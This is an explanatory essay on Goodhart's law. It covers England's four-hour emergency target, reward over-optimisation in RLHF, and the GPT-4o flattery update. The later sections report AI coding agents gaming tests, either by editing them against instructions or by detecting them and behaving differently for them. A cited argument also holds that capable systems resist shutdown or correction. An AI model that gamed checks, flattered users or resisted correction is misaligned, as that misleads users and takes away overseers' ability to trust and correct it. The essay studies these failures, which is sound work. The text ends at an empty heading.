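Bevan and Hood found gaming by between 7% and 33% of organisations in the studies they reviewed, but nobody had audited the data systematically, so they could not say how much of the improvement was genuine. They give one reason to think targets had some real effect. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, and in March 2003 between 10% and 22% of their patients waiting for a planned admission had waited over a year, while England reported almost no such patients. Some English trusts had also manipulated their waiting lists, but the known cases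 involved about 6,000 records.

### Using the jump at four hours

To learn whether the target helped patients, Gruber and colleagues needed to know what would have happened without it. This was difficult because the target applied everywhere in England and nobody had collected waiting times systematically beforehand. They had records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to deaths. From these they estimated the effect of the target by a technique called *bunching*, which economists developed to study how people respond to tax thresholds. It worked in four steps:

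1. They counted the patients who left in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the counts before 180 minutes and after 400. Between those points, the curve estimates how many would have left at each time if nothing special happened at four hours. The upper limit of 400 makes the surplus of departures before four hours equal to the shortfall after it.
2. They fitted similar curves to the death rate, the admission rate and other outcomes at each length of stay, this time leaving out the stretch from 180 to 260 minutes.
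3. They allowed for the kind of patient the target had moved. People who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving them to before four hours raises the death rate there even if nobody's care changes. Suppose that 60% of the patients who left in the fourth hour would have done so anyway, with a 2.5% risk of death, and the other 40% would have stayed longer, with a 3.5% risk. The expected death rate is then 0.6 × 2.5% + 0.4 × 3.5% = 2.9%. (The proportions and risks here are invented, but 2.9% is the rate the researchers estimated.)
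4. They compared the expected rate with the actual one, which was about 2.5%. They attributed the difference to the target.

The target shortened stays by 21 minutes on average for patients in the 180-to-400-minute window, and by 59 minutes for those whose stays it cut from over four hours to under four. The table gives other estimates for patients who left in the fourth hour. The standard error indicates how much an estimate might vary by chance, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

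| Outcome | Expected without the jump | Effect of the target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 37.9% | +4.6 points | 0.8 |
| Tests in the emergency department | 2.37 | +0.11 | 0.05 |
| Days in hospital | 2.30 | +0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cost over 30 days | $2,607 | +$129 | $34 |
| Died within 30 days | 2.9% | −0.4 points | 0.1 |
| Died within 90 days | 4.8% | −0.4 points | 0.1 |
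| Died within a year | 9.0% | −0.3 points | 0.2 |

The first rows of the table support the critics. Doctors admitted more patients, but those patients had no more procedures and the average time in hospital barely changed. Gruber and colleagues infer that many of the extra admissions were "placeholders", made to stop the four-hour clock and paid for by the government.

Deaths within 30 days fell by 14% (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 18%). By one year the estimated fall was 3%, and the interval just includes zero. The percentage is smaller mainly because more people die of other causes over a year, but the later estimate is also less certain. If the benefit lasted exactly one year, each year of life gained cost about $43,000, slightly above the range Britain normally applied when judging whether treatments were worth paying for. The journal version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports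 the same figures of 21 minutes and 14%.

### What the mortality result rests on

The method assumes that the target did not affect the waits or the care of patients who left within three hours. If doctors neglected these patients to treat those near the four-hour limit, the estimates would miss the harm. The researchers tested this by looking at new arrivals when many people in the queue were close to four hours. Arrivals likely to need three and a half to four hours waited noticeably longer, so doctors switched their attention to patients about to pass the limit. Arrivals likely to leave within three hours showed no such effect.

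The method also assumes that, among patients who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours, those whom staff moved forward were no healthier than those they left. This matters more for the deaths, because if doctors hurried out stable patients and kept dying ones, the death rate before four hours would fall without anybody being saved. Age and arrival by ambulance showed no sign of selection. A score for previous illness did, but the patients moved forward had worse records, which should make the estimated benefit too small. A prediction of death from age, sex, ambulance arrival and previous illness showed no significant selection, but it explained only 6% of the variation in deaths. Doctors at the bedside can see much that the prediction omits, so they may still have selected patients by how ill they looked at the time.

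There are two better reasons to believe the result. First, a department usually had only three or four patients nearing the limit at once, and about as many doctors on duty, so staff had little chance to choose among them. Second, deaths fell most from sepsis, stroke and other vascular conditions, where quicker treatment would be expected to help, while cancer deaths did not change significantly. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, larger cuts in waiting went with larger falls in mortality, but larger rises in admissions did not. On days when the wards were crowded, the target produced fewer extra admissions but about the same fall in deaths. Patients therefore seem to have benefited from faster care and not from the placeholder beds.

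However, the estimate does not cover the whole policy. It compares hospitals that had a four-hour limit with the same hospitals, staff and computers without one, not with the hospitals of 2003. The clock starts when a patient enters the department, so the study does not count time in an ambulance outside, or deaths among people for whom no ambulance came. Evidence from Australia, which introduced a similar rule, is less decisive. Open Forum reports that a study of 16 hospitals there found less crowding but no clear answer on 30-day deaths.

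### An agent with two tasks

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model that helps explain when a target is worth having despite such distortions. In the model, an agent does two tasks for a principal, who can measure only one of them. Paying for the measured task encourages more work on it but may draw effort away from the other.

Suppose a doctor divides her effort between speed, which the hospital can measure, and careful diagnosis, which it cannot. With no bonus, she cares enough about her patients to put five units into each. The value to patients is speed multiplied by care, because neither is any use without the other. The table shows what happens as the hospital strengthens a bonus for speed. In the middle column, the bonus makes her work harder overall, and each step adds three units of speed and removes one of care. In the last column, she has no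 more effort to give, so each unit of speed she adds removes a unit of care.

| Strength of bonus | Value if she can work harder | Value if her effort is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| 1 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| 2 | 11 × 3 = 33 | 7 × 3 = 21 |
| 3 | 14 × 2 = 28 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| 5 | 20 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 |

A moderate bonus helps the first doctor's patients and a strong one harms them. For the second doctor, any bonus makes things worse. In Holmström and Milgrom's model the best bonus b is

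b = (B₁ − s × B₂) / (1 + rσ²/m)

B₁ and B₂ are the value of one more unit of speed and of care, and s is how much care the doctor gives up for each extra unit of speed. In the denominator, m is how much speed each step of the bonus produces, σ² is how much luck affects the measure, and r is how strongly the doctor dislikes uncertain pay. In the example, B₁ and B₂ are both 5 before any bonus. If s is one third, the numerator is positive and some bonus is worthwhile, but if s is 1, the numerator and the best bonus are both zero. More luck in the measure weakens the best bonus but does not eliminate it. The formula also counts the doctor's effort as a drawback, which the table ignores, so it gives a slightly weaker bonus. The advice to pay no bonus depends on the doctor working reasonably well for a flat salary.

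Neglecting work that a target does not cover can seriously harm patients. Bevan and Hood describe a hospital that met its target for new eye clinic appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. In the emergency departments, by contrast, the number of treatments per patient did not fall detectably, and getting patients to specialists sooner was itself part of good care. Any such harm there may have been small, or the effect on care may even have been positive.

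Bevan and Hood cite the model to argue that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent serious distortion. They are right, but in the table the first doctor's patients benefit most when she gives them less care than she did with no bonus. A hospital needs to know how much care its patients lose when it treats them faster, as well as how much time it saves.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

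The NHS last met the 95% standard over a full year in 2013–14, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E*, published in September 2026. Performance fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and recovered to 74.9% in 2025–26. The standard is formally still 95%, but since 2023 NHS England, which runs the service, has set lower interim targets. The target was 78% for March 2026. It is 82% for 2026–27, as Patient Safety Learning reports, and the aim for 2028–29 is 85%.

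NHS England had earlier planned to abolish the four-hour target. Black (2022) opposed this in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, citing complete English records in which much longer waits were associated with more deaths among admitted patients. There was one extra death for every 82 admitted patients who waited six to eight hours, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. Ministers later dropped the planned replacement, as HSJ reported in *Ministers ditch NHS England’s A&E target review*.

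The current argument is over how hospitals reach the lower targets. In March 2025, NHS England offered £150 million for buildings and equipment, partly to trusts with the best or most improved results that month. One trust rose from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March, then fell back further than any other trust that had climbed into the top ten. *Capital Incentive Schemes* (Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle, 2025), a report for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, sees a risk of gaming. But it also says that the national changes may be ordinary variation, and that the trust with the largest jump in any month will probably slip afterwards, whatever it did. Its complaint about minor-injury units is stronger, because some trusts could count visits to these units in the figures for their main department, which improved the score without any change in that department.

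In February 2026 the trade journal HSJ (2026) reported on an NHS England board paper that proposed focusing on children, patients who would not need a bed, and "near miss" breaches. RCEM's president, Ian Higginson, asked how this would help an elderly patient facing 12 hours or more for a bed. His predecessor, Adrian Boyle, had already told The Independent that the 78% threshold was "effectively neglecting our oldest and sickest patients".

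In the data from 2011 to 2013, about 24% of visits to major departments ended in admission to the same hospital. If a hospital met the four-hour limit for every other patient but for no admitted patient, it would score 76%. That is far below a 95% target but only two points short of 78%, and visits to minor-injury units could make up the difference. A hospital could therefore meet the lower target while almost all of the patients most likely to die waited more than four hours.

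A further £80 million was available for March 2026, and this time a trust seeking the main award also had to keep waits of 12 hours or more below 5%. This gives hospitals a reason to attend to the patients the four-hour figure leaves out, much as Boothman and colleagues had recommended. The national four-hour result was 77.1% (64.1% in major departments), the best since summer 2021 but still short of the target. More than 135,000 people waited at least 12 hours that month, as RCEM's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance ‘no cause for celebration’* (2026) pointed out.

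Each side has continued to publish figures in its favour. NHS England announced record numbers of patients dealt with within four hours (*Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers*, 2026). RCEM responded to the October figures by saying that over 170,000 people had waited more than 12 hours (Church, *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*, 2026). Both can be true, because a five-hour wait and a fifteen-hour wait count the same against the target. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* reports that the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more has tripled since before the pandemic. It cites official analysis suggesting that these patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours. Some of that difference may exist because sicker people wait longer for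 beds, but that does not justify concentrating on patients close to the four-hour limit.

### How a gamed target can still help

In 2012 a doctor might have admitted a patient ten minutes before the four-hour limit mainly to meet the target. The patient might still have been better off, because the same pressure had led the doctor to see them an hour sooner. The target led to both gaming and better care, and the better care appears to have had more effect on deaths within 30 days. This was possible because hospitals could not get 95% of patients out of the department in time through gaming alone. They also had to assess and treat people faster, including many who were seriously ill.

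Campbell's law, that pressure on an indicator corrupts it, therefore held in English hospitals, though the target still had some use. But the estimate of lives saved comes from a time when hospitals had to move nearly every patient through quickly. It gives little support to a 78% target, which a hospital can approach by speeding up care for patients who don't need to be admitted.

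## Language models trained on human approval

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no instrument that measures whether an answer is honest, clear and useful. They therefore ask people which answers they prefer and train the model to write more answers like those. Approval is a reasonable proxy for quality because people often recognise the better answer. But they also like being agreed with, and they can't always tell when a confident answer is wrong.

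Part of what makes an answer good doesn't depend on whether people approve of it. A recommended dose of medicine is safe or dangerous whatever the patient thinks of the advice. Advice about a quarrel with a friend can't be checked against a known correct answer, but following it can still turn out badly.

### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it on example prompts with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback:

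1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.
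3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is now the *reward*, the number that training pushes up.
4. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts away from a frozen copy of its starting point.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop. The reward model is necessary because the language model writes too many answers during training for people to rate. The method can be very effective. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained this way to one with 175 billion parameters and no comparable training.

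The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, which is zero when the trained model gives every answer the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities change. Training maximises the average reward minus λK, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward.

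An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what the penalty does. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives a good one (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward gives 60% of the weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, perhaps a confident tone. Only the bad answer has this feature, so the rewards are 0.54 for the good answer, 0.36 for the mediocre one and 0.64 for the bad one.

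| Penalty λ | Chance of the bad answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With a strong penalty, training mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one. As the penalty weakens, the reward keeps rising, but the bad answer becomes the most common. A developer who checked the reward model on the untrained model's answers would have found little wrong, because the untrained model rarely gave the bad answer.

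### What selection does to a noisy measure

Developers can also apply optimisation pressure without retraining the model. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The method is simple enough that researchers can work out exactly what selection does.

Suppose the measure M is the goal G plus an independent error E, and that G and E each have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so M has variance 2 and standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 on M.

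Its expected quality is lower. For normal variables,

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)).

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winning answer scores about 1.8 on the goal, and the other 1.8 is error in its favour. A perfect judge would have chosen an answer that scored 2.5 on the goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant list this selection on noise first among the ways a proxy fails, and it is fairly harmless. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner scores about 5.4 on the measure and 2.7 on the goal. The gap between the two scores widens, but the chosen answer still improves.

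### When large errors are common

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied what happens when such errors are more common, which statisticians call a heavier tail.

Suppose half of all answers are good (worth 1) and half are poor (worth 0). A good answer needs an error of at least m − 1 to reach a cut-off of m, and a poor one needs an error of at least m. The table shows the share of good answers among those that pass, for three kinds of error with a similar spread.

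| Cut-off | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |

For the exponential error, the chance of exceeding x is e^−x. A good answer is therefore e (about 2.7) times as likely to pass as a poor one at any cut-off, so raising the cut-off does not improve selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the *weak* form of Goodhart's law. For the power-law error in the table, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³. A good answer is eight times as likely to pass at a cut-off of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely at 11, because nearly all scores that high are due to error. Raising the cut-off here makes selection worse, which is the *strong* form of the law.

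El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also found that if the goal has the heavier tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide to it under strong selection. For cases where strong selection backfires, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, it can be counterproductive to select less than about the top half. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%.

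As long as the error is independent of the goal, though, selection cannot do worse on average than picking at random. A better answer is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so the share of good answers in the table falls towards 50% but never below it. Selection can do worse when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

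Flattery is plausibly a dependent error of this kind. If a user has a delusion, an answer may win extra approval because it endorses the delusion, which is also what makes the answer bad.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content, using a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, but the version with the highest measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the simulation shows only that such a gap is possible.

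### The peak and decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimised language models of the GPT-3 family against the smaller reward models. The gold model could score any number of answers, so they could track its score, which represented the goal, at every stage of optimisation.

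The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of K, these curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula based on results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

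Independent normal noise can't explain the peak, because the gold score would keep rising under such noise. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the peak to extreme values. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Reward models did better when they were larger or had more training data. The penalty on K did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, and had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

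The experiment uses the gold judge to measure how far a small model departs from a larger model's judgments, but it can't show how far either departs from what people want. People can also approve of the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. They also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the judge.

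Later work has found over-optimisation in other training methods too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and tested how much the amount of data matters. In their theory, the possible gain grows with the square root of either K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The best gold scores fitted this closely as the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, although for the smallest reward model the logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well. Extra data helps little in either case. Using 500 times as many comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm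 by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of a batch of draws from a normal distribution, which is close to the best-of-100 calculation.

The decline also appears when performance is measured against correct answers. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy was already falling between the first few checkpoints, with no sign of the early improvement that Gao and colleagues saw.

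That difference is less surprising than it looks, because an imperfect reward does not guarantee that quality will decline. For example, a reward model that scores every answer exactly two points too high still ranks the answers correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on when quality improves steadily, peaks and then declines, falls at once, or falls and then recovers.

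### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

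The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account gives figures for how much each change contributed.

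Before release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. No release test measured flattery, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because users liked it.

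The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault because it relied on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. The testers had no better numbers, but they judged the model against an idea of good behaviour that did not depend on whether users liked it. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for flattery and block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

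### Measurements of flattery in 2026

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether human approval is to blame for flattery in general, as the incident might suggest. They studied three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Their three tests checked whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, adopts the user's opinions, or flatters people who ask for personal advice.

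Much of the flattery appeared before any training on preferences. Models that had only learned to predict text abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this but made the models more likely to agree with users' opinions and to flatter people seeking advice. Training on preferences then raised the scores in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose much more, from 82% to 94%, in a later stage that rewarded answers a computer could verify.

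This is good evidence against treating preference training as the only or even the main source of flattery in models like these. It does not rule out an effect from the thumbs-up button, because these developers trained on fixed sets of compared answers, while OpenAI added a reward based on its own users' clicks. Fine-tuning examples can also come from existing models, as some of OpenAI's do, and could pass on flattery those models learned from human approval.

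In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) examined how flattery affects people's decisions. They gave 1,500 people economic choices, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% had expected the opposite. Participants apparently allowed for the slant and still learned something, since their accuracy improved on tasks with a correct answer.

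A version told to flatter more weakened this effect but did not reverse it. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that more flattery does not always win more approval. When the researchers sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, those models flattered about as much on average as their own chatbot, and the researchers found no upward trend over time.

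These results are reassuring about ordinary decisions, but they are much weaker evidence about someone in distress who talks to a chatbot every night, which is closer to what worried OpenAI. Flattery is also still hard to measure. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's Gemini models and found that average flattery was low and that more flattering answers tended to be less truthful. But a single AI judge gave both scores at once, and 94% of the truthfulness scores were the best possible, so the link may partly reflect how that judge assigns scores.

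### Whether optimisation needs a limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. Whether this gap does harm under strong optimisation depends on the tail of its distribution, meaning how likely very large errors are. Nobody can measure that tail without a mathematical description of the goal, so developers can't know in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. The paper also argues that a capable system would tend to resist correction, since staying in operation helps with almost any objective, so optimising too far could mean an irreversible loss of control. It proposes stopping training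 early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model.

The premises about imperfect training and imperfect objectives are hard to dispute, but they don't show that the harmful case is likely. A gap can be harmless, as with the reward model that scores everything two points too high. Maier and colleagues call the strong form of Goodhart's law only a "plausible default". They find it plausible because a complex goal has many aspects the proxy leaves out, and the gap can grow along any of them. But an omitted aspect suffers only if sacrificing it raises the score. This can happen with flattery, but that example doesn't show how common the problem is.

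Researchers can sometimes also predict the curve. Gao and colleagues predicted it far beyond the range they had fitted, and Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for setting K from the amount of comparison data. Both studies relied on an artificial judge. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings instead. They estimate the gain in quality as A√K + BK, where A reflects how closely the score follows people's ratings and B reflects whether the gain is starting to level off. A few hundred answers, each rated by several people, can be enough to estimate both before any optimisation begins. But they checked the forecast only up to K = 0.10, and choosing the better of two answers already gives K ≈ 0.19. When they trained a real model, the gain was about half what the ideal calculation implied. Such forecasts can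 guide gentle optimisation, but they can't predict where quality would collapse under much stronger optimisation.

Developers do not need to know the breaking point in advance if they can notice the damage and undo it. OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that went past such a point, and reversed it within days. The argument therefore depends heavily on the damage being irreversible, and so on the claim that capable systems will resist correction. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to avoid shutdown or replacement, but they acknowledge that some philosophers, including David Thorstad, dispute that such behaviour is inevitable.

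In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give the argument a firmer mathematical basis. They study an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed objective about outcomes. They prove that a safe objective must contain at least a certain amount of information about what people want. That minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case the first choices prove impossible. They also prove that a limited amount of optimisation can be better than none, a result they call Goldilocks' law. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they distinguish catastrophe from disappointment by comparing the result with what would have happened without the agent.

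The minimum depends on the assumptions. Suppose value runs up to 1, anything below 0.5 counts as catastrophic, and pursuing an unrelated objective yields about 0.01. If an agent could bring about any particular outcome in only one environment in a million, the formula requires about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Developers have far more preference data. Marklund and colleagues expect the minimum to be impossibly large because they assume that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that an agent would need millions or billions of them. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

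There is weaker support for restricting a model's size than for stopping optimisation early. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models allowed a greater amount of useful optimisation, and that a larger language model reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one, though they compared only two sizes. Developers who penalise K already do something similar to stopping early for each reward they use. A general limit would also need a unit, and K is unsuitable because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-N for the same improvement. A cap that barely restrained one method could stop the other before it had done any good.

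## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Software seems to offer a firmer measure than human approval, because a computer can run a program and check its output, and a confident explanation does not change the result. Programmers have long done this with *unit tests*, short pieces of code that run part of a program on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one.

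A *coding agent* is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and see the results. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with the reward coming from tests instead of a reward model. They usually use the same kind of measure to compare finished agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

### What a passing test proves

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that reports whether a number is prime, and tests it on 7, 8 and 13. A function that looks for divisors will pass, but so will one that calls every odd number prime or one that just stores the three expected answers. Adding a test on 9 would expose the odd-number function, but an agent that could read the new test could store a fourth answer and still pass.

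Arithmetic provides a standard here that is independent of the tests, which check three cases. For larger programs the standard is harder to state, because people also want software that is fast, secure, easy to change and suited to its users, and tests check only part of this. Tests also don't check how the agent reached its result, so a sound solution and a fabricated one can earn the same reward, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out.

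*Reward hacking* is the usual name for gaming by an AI system, meaning that it gets a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend. The survey also cites a stricter definition, under which optimising the proxy must lower expected performance on the true objective. Most studies of coding agents use the looser definition and count individual shortcuts.

Someone who misunderstands prime numbers could write the odd-number function by honest mistake. Storing the answers could be honest only if the instruction was simply to make three tests pass, since it would then be a literal reading of an ambiguous request. Classifying a shortcut therefore requires knowing what the agent was told and, as far as possible, how it understood the task.

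### How often agents take shortcuts

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3. It found shortcuts in 0.7% of the model's attempts at HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Shortcuts were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and in every attempt at one of those problems, o3 eventually took a shortcut. RE-Bench let the agent see the entire scoring program, which may have made that program easier to exploit. But the cause of the difference is uncertain, because the RE-Bench problems may also have been harder and the software around the model was different.

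These counts are probably too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench, used another model to flag suspicious attempts on HCAST, and reviewed the candidates by hand. When it tried both methods on an older model's RE-Bench attempts, the flagging model caught four of the five cases found and the search for high scores caught three.

People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for better scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. A few had cheated in easier ways that weren't available to the models, such as starting the clock late.

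It can take an expert to tell a shortcut from a clever solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by altering tests to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by violating the specification. The tasks were short programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and repairs to larger programs from SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, a test that had expected 4 might now expect 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required both answers. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that neither the known correct repair nor the unrepaired program could pass. They also told the agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted it.

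GPT-5, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that detected a test and behaved differently for it.

These rates come from tasks that agents cannot pass honestly, where they get up to ten tries with feedback after each failure. They do not mean that three quarters of GPT-5's passes on the ordinary SWE-bench were false. But real projects sometimes contain mistaken tests, and an agent that conceals the contradiction between the test and the task leaves its user worse off than one that reports it.

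### Whether unclear instructions are to blame

An agent cannot satisfy both a specification and a test that contradicts it. Zhong and colleagues examined whether this conflict explains cheating by trying four wordings of the instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest asked for a function that followed the specification and passed all the tests, and both GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. Both rates stayed above 85% when the instructions no longer required passing the tests, so the conflicting demands were not the main cause. The strictest version, which told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, cut GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%. Wording mattered less on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

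METR had less success with rewording. It gave o3 five versions of the instructions for one RE-Bench problem and ran 20 attempts with each. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results. Under the original instructions, o3 planned a shortcut in 80% of attempts, and asking it not to cheat left the rate at 80%. When asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, it planned a shortcut in 95%. That increase is only three attempts and may be chance, but the request did not solve the problem. When o3 was told that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease, the rate was still 70%.

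In at least some cases, o3 could recognise what the user wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it consistently judged its shortcut acceptable, so it may have misunderstood what the user wanted. METR also counted as cheating a case in which agents wrote code to read the answers, wrongly assuming they were available. That label is debatable, since there were no answers to read.

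Restricting what agents could do was more reliable than asking them not to take shortcuts. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful shortcuts on the altered SWE-bench tasks almost disappeared, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary versions. Letting agents read the tests without editing them restored performance on the ordinary versions, though agents could still write code that recognised a test. Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help reduced its shortcut rate from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The same option reduced the rate much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

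### What training on the measure adds

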